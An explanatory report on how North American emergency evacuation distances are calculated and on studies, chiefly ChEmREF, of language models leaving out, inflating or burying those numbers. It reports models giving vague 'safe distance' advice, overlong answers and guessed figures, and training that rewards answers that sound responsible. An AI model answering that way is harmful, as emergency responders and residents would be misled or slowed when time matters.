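# Numerical errors and verbosity in language-model guidance for emergencies

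## How emergency distances are set, and what a language model is asked to supply

Emergency responders and members of the public can now ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what to do in an emergency. A firefighter who finds a small chlorine cylinder leaking on a delivery truck might ask how far away to move people. The useful part of the answer is one to three numbers, which the firefighter needs before the gas reaches anyone. Other emergency questions also call for a number, such as how long to cool a burn or how fast to press on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped.

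Chemical spills are a good case for studying how such answers go wrong. Official distances exist for more than 200 materials, and the laboratory that calculates them publishes its method, so anyone can compare a model's number with the official one and find out what the official one means. The reference value is the official number for a stated set of conditions. For the same chemical, it can be 100 feet in one situation and a mile in another.

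### The guidebook and its two distances

In North America, the official distances appear in the *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), which the US Department of Transportation, Transport Canada and Mexico's transport secretariat developed with help from CIQUIME, an Argentine information centre for chemical emergencies. Its users are firefighters, police officers and other emergency staff who may be first at a road or rail accident involving hazardous materials (HAZMAT), substances whose release can harm people, property or the environment. Most are not chemists. They use the book for roughly the first 15 minutes of an incident, according to *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, Michael Kaminski's 2025 technical report for Argonne National Laboratory, which documents the distances. After that, specialists should be on the scene or on the telephone.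 The guidebook has limited value at a factory or on board a ship or aircraft.

A responder starts with the four-digit identification number on the vehicle's placard or in the shipping papers, such as 1017 for chlorine or 1005 for anhydrous ammonia. The responder looks up this number in the yellow pages, or the material's name in the blue pages if only the name is known, to find which of the 62 guides in the orange pages to use. Each guide covers a group of materials with similar properties. Its two facing pages describe the hazards, protective clothing, firefighting, and first aid, and include a short paragraph on evacuation. A green highlight in the index marks materials that are toxic to breathe or that give off toxic gas when they fall into water. For these, the responder also turns to the green pages, which contain the distance tables.

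The tables give two kinds of distance. The initial isolation distance is the radius of a circle around the spill that only responders with protective clothing and breathing equipment may enter. Inside the circle, the gas may be dangerous even upwind of the spill, because wind shifts, and it may be life-threatening downwind. The protective action distance is measured downwind from the spill. People within it could breathe enough gas to suffer serious harm or lose the ability to escape, so they should leave or shelter indoors. For practical purposes, the guidebook treats this area as a square whose sides equal the protective action distance. The spill is at the midpoint of the upwind side, which is at right angles to the wind.

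The entry for a small chlorine spill is 200 ft of isolation in all directions, then protection for 0.2 miles downwind by day or 0.9 miles by night. A small spill is 55 US gallons (208 litres) or less, usually from one drum, one small cylinder or a minor leak in a larger container. Day is from sunrise to sunset.

So the firefighter's question has a short answer, which is to keep everyone back 200 ft in every direction and to evacuate or shelter people up to 0.2 miles downwind by day, or 0.9 miles at night. Because the downwind zone is a square, it covers 0.04 square miles by day and 0.81 at night, about twenty times the area.

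### How Argonne calculates a distance

Argonne, a US government laboratory outside Chicago, works out the distance for each material by simulating a very large number of different accidents, rather than one typical accident, and looking at how far the gas travels in all of them.

The first step is to establish how the material is shipped around the continent. Federal rules specify which containers may carry it, and shipping data and incident records show which are used and how often each kind leaks. For chlorine, ammonia and a few other high-volume chemicals, Argonne built separate profiles from rail waybills and supply-chain studies. Most leaks happen without a crash. In the class of pressurised tank car that carries chlorine, valve failures, corrosion and similar faults in transit cause 24 times as many releases as accidents do, though most of these releases are minor.

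A computer model called CASRAM uses these profiles to generate up to 1,000,000 hypothetical incidents per material. It draws a random place, date and hour for each incident so that the set resembles the real record, with about 88 per cent of incidents in the United States, 7 per cent in Canada and 5 per cent in Mexico. It takes the weather for each place and hour from observations made between 1996 and 2015. It also draws the share of the container's contents that escapes, based on past incidents. If a 17,000-gallon rail car loses 240 gallons, that share is 0.014. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* (Brown, Policastro and colleagues, 2000) reports that the same laboratory generated a tenth as many incidents for the 2000 edition.

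Next, CASRAM calculates how fast the material enters the air. A liquefied gas under pressure partly boils off the moment it escapes, and the rest may form a pool that evaporates more slowly. A second set of equations then calculates how the gas moves downwind and dilutes, based on wind, sunlight, turbulence and the type of land. Large releases of liquefied gas are modelled separately because the cloud is heavier than air and stays near the ground. For four common gases, including chlorine and ammonia, Argonne also measured in the laboratory how quickly plants, soil and water absorb the gas. Absorption can remove anywhere from almost none of the gas to more than 75 per cent of it on certain calm nights.

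The gas thins out with distance, so the analysis needs a health threshold to determine where it no longer poses a serious danger. The preferred threshold is AEGL-2, the second of three Acute Exposure Guideline Levels. It is the concentration above which people, including children and other especially sensitive people, could suffer lasting or serious harm or find it harder to escape. For 109 of the 163 chemicals in the analysis, the threshold is based on AEGL values for the chemical itself or a close chemical relative. Where neither these nor a comparable industry guideline exists, Argonne generally takes the concentration that kills half of a group of test animals in an hour and divides it by 100. The safe distance for one simulated incident is the distance to the furthest point downwind where the gas concentration still exceeds the threshold.

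At this stage each material has up to a million safe distances. Argonne sorts them into four groups (small or large spill, day or night) and takes the 90th percentile of each, which is the shortest distance that would be safe in at least 90 per cent of the group's simulated incidents. This figure, rounded up to the next tenth of a mile, is printed as the protective action distance.

The isolation distance comes from a similar calculation with a deadlier threshold, the concentration that kills half the test animals. Since 2008, the isolation distance for a gas has also had to be at least 15 per cent of its daytime protective action distance. Argonne added this minimum because many of the large-spill values looked too short, especially after fatal and near-fatal releases such as those at Minot, North Dakota, in 2002 and Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. The minimum now determines the isolation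 distance for most gases. The result is then rounded up to one of eleven fixed values between 100 ft and 3,000 ft. For a small chlorine spill, 15 per cent of the daytime distance of 0.18 miles is about 143 ft, which rounds up to the printed value of 200 ft.

### What the 90th percentile leaves out

Argonne National Laboratory illustrates the method with percentiles from its analysis for the 2020 edition, because the statistical procedure has not changed. The distances below are in miles and apply to small spills.

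| Material and time | 50th | 70th | 80th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, day | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | **0.18** | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Chlorine, night | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.59 | **0.86** | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Ammonia, day | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Ammonia, night | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | **0.09** | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Rounded up, the 90th-percentile distances for chlorine match those in the current guidebook, 0.2 miles by day and 0.9 miles at night. In half of the simulated daytime leaks, the gas concentration fell below the threshold within about 475 ft. In one leak out of ten it stayed above the threshold beyond the 90th-percentile distance, and in one out of a hundred beyond 0.88 miles, more than four times the printed distance. The night-time distances are all longer, because calm night air dilutes a cloud slowly, but the 99th-percentile distance is a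 smaller multiple of the printed one.

Argonne uses the 90th percentile rather than the 99th because a distance that is too long also does harm. Its stated aim is to balance protection of the public against the risks and costs of overreacting to a spill, and it expresses that balance as a 90 per cent level of protection. Brown and colleagues gave the same reason in 2000, and the level dates from the 1993 edition. For small daytime chlorine leaks, moving to the 99th percentile would increase the distance from 0.2 to 0.9 miles and the area to clear about twentyfold, to cover nine more leaks in every hundred. The one or two crews present 15 minutes into an incident would have many more buildings to evacuate.

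An earlier change to the tables follows the same logic. Some entries cover a class of chemicals, such as "compressed gas, toxic, flammable", for shipments without an entry of their own. Until 2008 Argonne gave each class the distance of its most dangerous member. It then switched to the median member, partly because the old rule could lead to an excessive response in a major incident, and partly because it had put so many entries above 7 miles that long distances no longer distinguished the most dangerous materials.

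The reference distance therefore reflects both physics and a judgement about acceptable risk. The air beyond it may still be contaminated, and the guidebook warns that people who have moved that far may not be completely safe. The people who set the distance knew that the hazard can sometimes extend farther and chose a shorter distance, so a language model that gives a longer one is not correcting an official mistake. This does not settle whether the longer distance is safer.

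The printed figures are also less precise than they look. In the 2020 analysis, the daytime 90th percentile for a small ammonia spill was 0.02 miles, roughly 100 ft, but the smallest value in the downwind columns is 0.1 miles. Rounding alone therefore makes the distance five times as long and takes it past the 99th percentile. The isolation distance for the same spill is 100 ft, the smallest value listed. A model that answers "120 ft" differs from the official figure by 20 per cent, but this probably makes no practical difference.

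### One chemical, several correct numbers

A reference value is useful only with its conditions, as the distances for ammonia show. Ammonia is one of six gases involved in the great majority of toxic-gas transport incidents in which responders consult the guidebook, and a separate table lists distances for large spills of these gases by container and wind speed. *UN/NA 1005*, a datasheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reproduces the 2024 distances for ammonia. Where the table below has a range, the shorter distance applies in wind above 12 mph and the longer one in wind below 6 mph.

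| Ammonia release, no fire | Isolate in all directions | Protect downwind, day | Protect downwind, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spill | 100 ft | 0.1 mi | 0.1 mi |
| Multiple small cylinders | 100 ft | 0.1–0.2 mi | 0.1–0.5 mi |
| Agricultural nurse tank | 200 ft | 0.2–0.3 mi | 0.2–0.9 mi |
| Highway tank truck or trailer | 500 ft | 0.3–0.5 mi | 0.4–1.1 mi |
| Rail tank car | 1,000 ft | 0.6–1.0 mi | 0.8–2.6 mi |

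The isolation distance varies by a factor of ten and the protective action distance by a factor of 26, and each figure is correct for its own row and column.

The distance usually quoted for ammonia, 330 ft, comes from the orange pages, not from this table. Ammonia belongs to Guide 125, "Gases - Toxic and/or Corrosive". The evacuation paragraph of that guide, on page 180 of the 2024 edition, begins with an "immediate precautionary measure", which is to isolate the area for at least 100 metres (330 ft) in all directions. It then refers the reader to the green pages for highlighted materials, which include ammonia. The last lines increase the isolation distance to one mile in all directions if a tank, rail car or tank truck is burning, because the container may burst and throw fragments.

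The 330 ft figure is a first precaution for every substance in Guide 125, and those substances vary widely. For a small spill, the table lists 100 ft of isolation for ammonia and 1,000 ft for cyanogen chloride, so 330 ft is too long for ammonia and too short for cyanogen chloride.

The guidebook's instructions on page 349 mostly settle which distance a responder should use at a small ammonia leak. For a highlighted material with no fire, the responder is to go directly to the distance table and also consult the guide. That makes 100 ft the reference value for a small spill of known ammonia. A distance of 330 ft is still defensible, because the guide page says "at least" and a crew that has read only that page will have followed official advice. Argonne National Laboratory acknowledges that isolation distances in the green and orange pages can differ substantially, and explains that its own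 figures consider only the danger of breathing the gas, not fire or explosion. It says future editions will bring the two into line.

Checking a model's answer requires knowing the type of incident. For ammonia, an answer of "330 ft" is 230 per cent above the table value for a small spill, two-thirds below the value for a leaking rail car, and one-sixteenth of the official distance for a burning tank. A test that pairs "ammonia" with 330 ft without describing the spill would mark 100 ft wrong, although that is the table value for a small spill. Unit conversion can also complicate checking, because the orange pages convert 100 metres to 330 ft and the green pages convert it to 300 ft.

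The tables also leave out some conditions. The guidebook advises doubling both distances if a container releases all its contents at once, as it might after sabotage or a catastrophic crash. The downwind distance may also need to be longer in a valley or between tall buildings, in temperatures above 30°C, or when more than one large container leaks. The night-time distance may be more suitable for a daytime spill near sunset or over snow. Beyond this general advice, the guidebook gives no formula, and it reserves adjustments for technically qualified people. A chatbot that offers a precise distance "adjusted for today's weather" therefore goes beyond the official guidance.

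The firefighter specified chlorine and a small leak, but not whether it was day or night or whether anything was burning. A careful human adviser would either ask or give both distances, and giving both is quicker.

### How a language model produces an answer

A responder with the guidebook finds a row and reads across it. A language model on its own does something quite different.

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, including websites, books, manuals and forum posts. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a few digits), and the training software adjusts the model's internal values to make the token that actually came next more likely. After many adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It answers a question the same way, one token at a time, with each token depending on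 the question and the answer so far. It produces the digits in "330 ft" by the same process as the words around them. The software usually picks among likely tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question again can produce a different number.

This process can reproduce facts very well when the training text repeats them consistently. Emergency distances are harder because text about ammonia contains 100 ft, 330 ft, 500 ft, 1,000 ft and a mile, each correct under some condition, and that condition may appear in a column heading far from the number. In the guidebook, 330 ft appears in an ordinary sentence but 100 ft is in a table cell, and text extracted from the official PDF can break the table rows into scraps of one or two letters. A model probably learns the sentence more easily than the cell, although only the developers know what went into the training text.

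Old editions add to the confusion, because the guidebook comes out every four years and older copies stay online. PHMSA, the US agency responsible for the safe transport of hazardous materials, says the 2024 edition revised distances, including those in the large-spill table for the six common gases. A model's training data may contain the old distance more often than the current one.

The first stage of training produces a model that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers add preference training. In a common version, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with a high predicted score. Another AI model can replace some or all of the human raters.

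Preference training shapes tone, caution, layout and length, and it improves accuracy where raters can recognise an accurate answer. A rater without the guidebook can't easily tell whether 0.9 miles is right for a chlorine leak at night, but will notice at once whether the answer sounds responsible, mentions the emergency services and appears thorough. It is reasonable to like those qualities, but none of them guarantees that the distance is correct.

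Many chatbots can also search the web or read a document before they answer, which is called retrieval. A model that retrieves the correct table row no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But it still has to find the right page, row and column, and for ammonia a search could easily stop at page 180.

The answer the firefighter receives can fail in three ways when compared with the guidebook. An omission is an answer that gives no number where the official guidance gives one, such as advice to move people "to a safe distance". A wrong number is one that differs from the reference value for the same conditions, and it is an overstatement if larger and an understatement if smaller. Verbosity is length beyond what the question needs, through repetition, padding or irrelevant material, so the firefighter has to search the answer to find the 200 ft.

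## The ChEmREF test of language models on chemical emergencies

In *ChEmREF* (November 2025), Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California tested six language models against the guidebook and reported all three faults. Most answers left out numbers that the guidebook gives, many of the numbers that did appear were much too large, and the best model often wrote more than the question needed. The evidence on missing and wrong numbers is useful but coarse. The evidence on verbosity comes from 20 answers, and the only one printed in full was partly a response to what the researchers had asked for.

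### Three tasks and six models

ChEmREF, short for Chemical Emergency Response Evaluation Framework, has three tasks: identifying a chemical, recommending what to do about it, and answering exam questions on hazardous materials.

For the translation task, Surana and colleagues drew 100 chemicals at random from 1,035 in the 2024 guidebook and had the models convert each from one written format to another. The formats were either formal notations, such as the molecular formula or SMILES (which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text), or everyday labels, such as the common name or the four-digit UN number. An answer counted only if it matched the expected text exactly. The models averaged 91.7 per cent between formal notations, but only 60.5 per cent when translating to or from a common name. Most had trouble with UN numbers, which is a problem because responders read the UN number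 off the placard. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since the models saw a worked example and reasoned step by step only for the formal notations.

The exam task has 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 quizzes on ProProfs, a public quiz website. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 63.9 per cent. Across all models, accuracy was highest on workplace safety and hazard labelling (75.6 per cent) and lowest on a group of quizzes about chemical safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (46.5 per cent).

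The response task comes closest to the firefighter's question. Its 2,400 queries combine 100 chemicals, each written in four formal notations, with six topics from the guidebook: fire or explosion, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and leaks, and first aid. The models received no text from the guidebook, so the task measures what they had retained from training. In the sample prompt, a fire involving mercuric nitrate has started, and the model has to give recommendations on "fire control, explosion risks, and necessary evacuation procedures".

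Surana and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, compared each answer with the guidebook's text and marked it incorrect (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1). BERTScore measured how close each answer was to the guidebook in wording and meaning. For numbers, the researchers divided the gap between the model's value and the guidebook's by the guidebook's value. The average of these fractions is the mean absolute relative error (MARE), and lower is better.

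| Model | Type | Common-name translation, % | Judge score, % | BERTScore, % | MARE | Exam, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 68.0 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 2.0 | 63.9 |
| Med42 (70B) | medical | 61.9 | 50.8 | 80.5 | 3.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | general | 67.3 | 50.7 | 64.9 | 5.1 | 60.0 |
| ChemLLM (7B) | chemistry | 56.8 | 46.3 | 79.7 | 120.0 | 47.3 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | general | 60.0 | 42.7 | 52.0 | 3.8 | 49.0 |
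| Phi-4 (14B) | general | 48.7 | 25.2 | 79.9 | 2.8 | 60.0 |

The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The judge score, BERTScore and MARE are for the response task.

### Missing and wrong numbers

The best judge score, 52.7 per cent, is about what a model would get if all its answers were partly correct. Surana and colleagues say the models often had the outline right but lacked detail. For example, a model might recognise that responders need protective equipment but not mention gloves or eye protection.

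Where the guidebook's text contains a number, the models gave a number of the same kind, such as a length for a length or a time for a time, in only 20 per cent of cases. The number did not have to be correct, so an answer of three miles would count even if the guidebook had 330 ft. This finding on omissions is not in the table.

The 20 per cent figure is hard to interpret in more detail because the study does not break it down by model or topic, or give the number of queries it covers. It may also combine numbers of very different importance. PubChem's *ERG 2024 Guide Summary*, the US government chemical database's reprint of the guide pages, includes first-aid advice to flush skin or eyes with running water for at least 20 minutes. If the reference text included that line, an answer that said only "flush with water" would count as an omission, just like an answer with no evacuation distance.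 The figure supports the claim that these models usually left numbers out, but it does not show how often they left out evacuation distances.

The relative errors cover only the answers that contained a suitable number. If the reference value is 330 ft, an overestimate with a relative error of 2.0 is 990 ft. ChemLLM's average error of 120 would correspond to an answer of about 7.5 miles. A few enormous values can produce that average, and the study does not report the distribution of errors. Surana and colleagues inspected ChemLLM's answers by hand and found that the model tended to overestimate. They call their measure "cautiousness", although it treats distances that are too short the same way as distances that are too long. An underestimate cannot have a relative error above 1, so every average in the table must include some overestimates, but the study does not report how many answers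 were too low.

ChemLLM's developers had trained it on about 7 million chemistry questions and answers, but it evidently did not learn evacuation distances from them. It still ranks above Phi-3 in the study's overall average, by 62.0 to 59.5, because that average leaves out numerical error. Anyone choosing a model by the overall ranking would therefore overlook its numerical error, which matters most at a spill.

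### Which official number?

A relative error also depends on the choice of reference value. Surana and colleagues give 330 ft, the figure on ammonia's guide page, as their example of a safe distance for an ammonia leak. They do not say whether any of their reference values came from the distance table.

This could change the results considerably. Suppose the reference for ammonia was 330 ft. A model that answered 100 ft, the table's value for a small spill, would have a relative error of 0.7, and one that answered 1,000 ft, the correct distance for a rail car, would have an error of 2.0. GPT-4o's average error is also 2.0, so an error of that size can come entirely from the difference between two official distances for the same chemical.

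The published prompts don't give enough detail to choose between such values. One describes a chlorine leak near a populated area but leaves out the size of the leak, the container and the time of day, so even a person with the guidebook open could not pick a row of the table. The lack of detail partly excuses a wrong number. It is less of an excuse for giving no number, because the guide pages give a minimum distance that applies before anyone knows the details.

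The prompts also name chemicals differently from how they are identified in an emergency. A firefighter has a placard or a shipping paper, but three-quarters of the response queries identify the substance by a molecular formula or a structural code. A formula can fit more than one substance. C₄H₁₀O, which the study uses for tert-butyl alcohol, is also the formula of diethyl ether, so a model could give sound advice about the wrong chemical. Common names and UN numbers might have produced better answers, but the poor results with those labels in the translation task make that uncertain.

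### The sodium superoxide answer

Surana and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4o's recommendations, less than 1% of its answers, and report that the model frequently went beyond the prompt. They do not say how they chose the 20, how many were too long or how long they were, and they did not review the other five models for verbosity.

The answer they print concerns a fire involving sodium superoxide, a strong oxidizer, which makes other materials burn more fiercely. The answer is about 340 words long. After a short introduction, GPT-4o warns against using water, carbon dioxide or foam and recommends dry-powder extinguishers designed for metal fires. It then covers nearby combustible materials, ventilation and cooling. The only distance, an evacuation perimeter of at least 150 metres (500 ft), appears about 250 words in. The answer ends with advice to keep reassessing the hazard, wear protective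 equipment with breathing apparatus, and stay in communication.

Surana and colleagues count the evacuation distance, protective equipment and hazard assessment as extra material because they had asked about fire or explosion hazards. But they also ask for evacuation procedures in their sample prompt for a fire. GPT-4o's three headings (fire control, explosion risks and evacuation procedures) match the three requests in that prompt, so the researchers probably used the same wording for sodium superoxide. If so, GPT-4o was right to include a distance. It is also debatable whether the protective equipment is extra, since their sample answer for mercuric nitrate includes it.

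The answer is still too long. The sample answer for mercuric nitrate gives the same three headings, a distance and a line on protective equipment in 70 words. GPT-4o used nearly five times as many. Only about 75 of GPT-4o's words, those on reassessment, equipment and communication, go beyond a strict reading of the prompt. Most of the extra words explain points the prompt did ask about, such as how the reaction with water releases oxygen and feeds the fire. A responder who wanted the distance would have to read or skim past these explanations.

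GPT-4o's 150 metres could be too long or too short, depending on what was burning. The *Emergency Response Guidebook* assigns sodium superoxide to Guide 143, for unstable oxidizers, which sets an initial isolation distance of at least 25 metres for a spilled solid and 800 metres if a tank, rail car or highway tank is on fire. GPT-4o's figure is six times the shorter distance and less than a fifth of the longer one. If the question's wording matched the sample prompt, it mentioned a fire but no container, so either distance could have applied.

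The advice about water could matter more than the distance. Under Guide 143, responders should use water on a small fire and flood a large one from a distance. GPT-4o's first instruction, not to use water, contradicts this. Its basic chemistry is sound. Haz-Map's *Sodium superoxide*, an entry in an occupational-health database, also describes a vigorous reaction with water that gives off oxygen. Guide 143 warns of a violent reaction, but only if water gets inside the containers.

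The judge marked the answer partly correct, on the stated grounds that GPT-4o had not mentioned that containers may explode when heated or that runoff may create a fire or explosion hazard. Both points come from the guide's list of hazards, while its firefighting instructions and evacuation distances are in other parts. It looks as though Surana and colleagues asked GPT-4o for actions but compared its reply with a list of hazards. If so, the judge had no official text for checking the 150 metres or the advice about water, which would explain why it did not flag that advice.

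### Problems with the judge scores

Verbosity did not lower the judge scores. Surana and colleagues told the judge to accept extra information if it was relevant and accurate, and to penalise only significant omissions and errors. This is a reasonable way to check completeness, but it meant that GPT-4o, which wrote 340 words, could raise its score if the extra words happened to cover another point. The score of 52.7 per cent therefore does not measure how quickly a responder could find the useful line.

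It is also unclear which model judged the answers, because the main text names GPT-4 Turbo and the appendix names GPT-4o. If the appendix is right, the model with the highest score graded its own answers. Surana and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and compared the judge with a human rater. The rater was one of the authors, an emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials training and five years of field experience. The study describes a sample of 96 answers from three models, but its percentages fit 96 answers from each model better than 96 in total.

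| Model | Judge score, full test | Judge score, sample | Human score, sample | Agreement in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 69.8% | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Phi-4 | 25.2% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 94.8% |

Phi-4 has the lowest score in the full test and the highest in the sample, and the study does not explain why. Its two scores differ by 61 percentage points, which chance cannot plausibly explain, because the average of a random sample of 96 answers marked from 0 to 1 has a standard error of at most about 5 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also score 17 to 19 points higher in the sample, so the sample may have contained easier queries or the scoring may have changed.

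Another possibility is that Phi-4's judge score of 25.2 per cent is a mistake. Its other results on the response task are good, with a BERTScore almost equal to GPT-4o's and the second-lowest numerical error. Neither measure proves that its answers were correct, but both are hard to reconcile with a judge score half that of most other models. Until someone resolves the conflict, the score is a poor basis for ranking Phi-4, and there is reason for some caution about the other judge scores too.

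The human rater and the judge agreed on most answers, which gives the judge some support. For GPT-4o, their average scores were almost identical even though they disagreed on 24 per cent of the individual answers, because their differences mostly cancelled out. The study reports no second human rater. An outside firefighter or hazardous-materials specialist might have marked the answers differently, particularly where a response was accurate but slow to use.

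Other researchers may be able to settle some of these questions using the code and data that Surana and colleagues have released on GitHub as dill-lab/ChEmREF, which has folders for the models' raw outputs and the response-task evaluations. However, the repository's description lists "617+" exam questions where the paper has 865, and a version of Med42 built on Llama 3 where the paper describes one built on Llama 2.

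### Newer models and a newer test

All six models date from 2024, so their scores do not show how a chatbot would answer in December 2026. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models, so it is unknown whether current models still leave out four numbers in five. The released files should make a repeat fairly easy. A useful one would also specify the spill in each prompt and state which page of the guidebook supplied each reference value.

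*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) covers newer models but measures something different. It tests 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster, of which 2,000 are multiple-choice and 1,000 need a written answer. The models answered under three conditions: with no source text, with the one passage that contains the answer, and with that passage mixed among four misleading ones. For 200 of the written questions, experts split the reference answer into separate facts, 4.4 on average, and human raters counted how many each model had included.

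Performance fell sharply when the models had to find the right passage among the misleading ones, and even the strongest models left out some facts in complex cases. The models also ranked differently than they do on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a high general score is a poor reason to trust a model in a disaster. For chemical spills, the finding about misleading passages is the most relevant, because the guidebook lists several distances for the same chemical.

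Chen and colleagues did not measure how far a wrong number was from the right one. They describe their fact count as a way to avoid rewarding verbosity. It gives no credit for padding but doesn't penalize it either, so a model that buries the required facts in a page of text scores the same as one that states them in two lines.

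## Answers that leave the number out

When the guidebook gives a number, the models in the ChEmREF test gave one of the same kind only a fifth of the time. A model may never have learned the number, or may have learned it but failed to produce it. The question may have left out details the model needed. Or the model's training may have rewarded advice that sounds sensible without a figure. Developers would fix each of these problems differently, so it helps to know which one caused the omission.

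### What counts as an omission

An answer omits a number if it gives no value for something the question asks about and the official guidance gives one for the stated conditions. It is best to count each quantity separately. The firefighter with the leaking chlorine cylinder needs an isolation distance and a downwind distance, so an answer that gives only 200 ft of isolation omits the downwind distance. If an answer gives 2,000 ft of isolation, that number counts as wrong rather than missing.

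An answer can also give a distance other than the one responders need. Surana and colleagues' sample answer for a chlorine leak begins with an instruction to stage emergency vehicles 300 ft from the edge of the spill. They would count that as a length, but it is not the distance to move residents. The share of answers with the needed distance may therefore be even lower than one in five.

Answers that leave out the number often contain vague phrases, admissions of ignorance, referrals or clarifying questions, but an answer can contain any of these and still give the number. The table shows six possible replies to the firefighter, who mentioned a small leak but not the time of day.

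| Reply | Distances omitted | What the firefighter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone 200 ft away. Evacuate or shelter people for 0.2 miles downwind by day, 0.9 at night. | None | Act at once |
| Keep people at a safe distance and stay upwind. | Both | Stay upwind, but guess how far |
| I don't know the official distances for chlorine. | Both | Look elsewhere |
| Look up 1017 in the green pages of the guidebook, or call the emergency number on the shipping papers. | Both | Find the distances, given a guidebook or a working phone |
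| How big is the leak, and is it day or night? | Both, until the next reply | Answer and wait |
| Keep everyone 200 ft away now. Is it day or night? | Downwind, until the next reply | Clear the circle while answering |

The vague phrase is probably the most harmful reply that omits the distance, because it looks like a complete answer. An admission of ignorance is more useful, since the firefighter knows at once to look elsewhere. The referral helps a crew with the guidebook in the cab, but it is little help to a resident who has only a phone and doesn't know what the green pages are.

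Asking about the leak's size wastes time here, because the firefighter has already said it is small. Asking about the time of day is reasonable, but only the downwind distance depends on it. The 200 ft applies day and night, so there is no reason to withhold it.

A rough number can be more useful than a vague phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) trains models to answer less precisely when they are unsure of the details. For example, a model that gives a different date for Einstein's birth each time it is asked, but always one in 1879, should answer "1879". Under the paper's scoring, a correct answer gets more credit the further it narrows the possibilities, a wrong answer loses a full point, and no answer scores zero. By that logic, "a few hundred feet" is worth something to the firefighter, while "a safe distance" is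 worth about as much as no answer because it rules nothing out.

### Numbers that a model has not learned or cannot recall

The simplest explanation for a missing number is that it was rare in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It shows that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appeared only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Evacuation distances are also hard to infer from other facts. The 0.9 miles for chlorine at night comes from simulated accidents and a chosen percentile, so a model is unlikely to work it out from general chemistry and needs the figure itself in its training text.

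But this analysis predicts wrong numbers more than missing ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always gives a higher average score than admitting ignorance. For example, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no points for admitting ignorance.

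Rarity also affects large and small models differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough for a phone, had failed to store 85 per cent.

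The gap between storing facts and recalling them was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from little-read pages and 99.5 per cent from popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from little-read pages and 84.6 per cent of those from popular ones. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

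A large current model may therefore have stored the chlorine distance even if it leaves it out of an answer. Models learn more easily from Wikipedia prose than from a table cell, so the results could be worse for evacuation distances. Even so, poor recall does not fully explain a missing number. Calderon and colleagues asked for short answers and nearly always got one, right or wrong. Fewer than 5 per cent of responses were non-attempts, could not be checked, or were correct only at a different level of detail. The ChEmREF prompts were for recommendations, and a model can write several paragraphs about hoses, clothing and ventilation without writing a sentence that needs a distance. The form of the question probably affects whether a number appears as much as the rarity of the fact does.

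Multiple-choice tests cannot show whether a model would leave out a number, because the correct number is among the options. *Pocket RAG* (2026) uses such a test to evaluate a first-aid assistant that runs on a phone, and acknowledges that the test does not capture open-ended dialogue in a real emergency.

### HandsOnAid, a small first-aid model

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a number was in a model's training text. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, could check part of that text because they did the last stage of training themselves, using a public set of questions and answers. They wanted a first-aid assistant that works on a phone without a signal, and started with Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They stored the parameters at reduced precision (4 bits each) so that the model would fit, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower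 set of examples).

The examples came from *FirstAidQA* (2025), by Muna, Salvi and colleagues. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote these question-and-answer pairs from sections of an Australian first-aid book. Of the 5,550 pairs, 4,441 were used for training. The answers averaged 44 words.

For the test, Salvi and colleagues wrote 41 new questions with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Eleven were about life-threatening emergencies. The reference answers followed the guidelines of ANZCOR, the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation committee, and included exact numbers, such as 20 minutes of cooling for a burn. A medical professional reviewed them all. Four language models from different companies then graded each of the assistant's answers from 0 to 5 and were not told which version of the assistant had written it.

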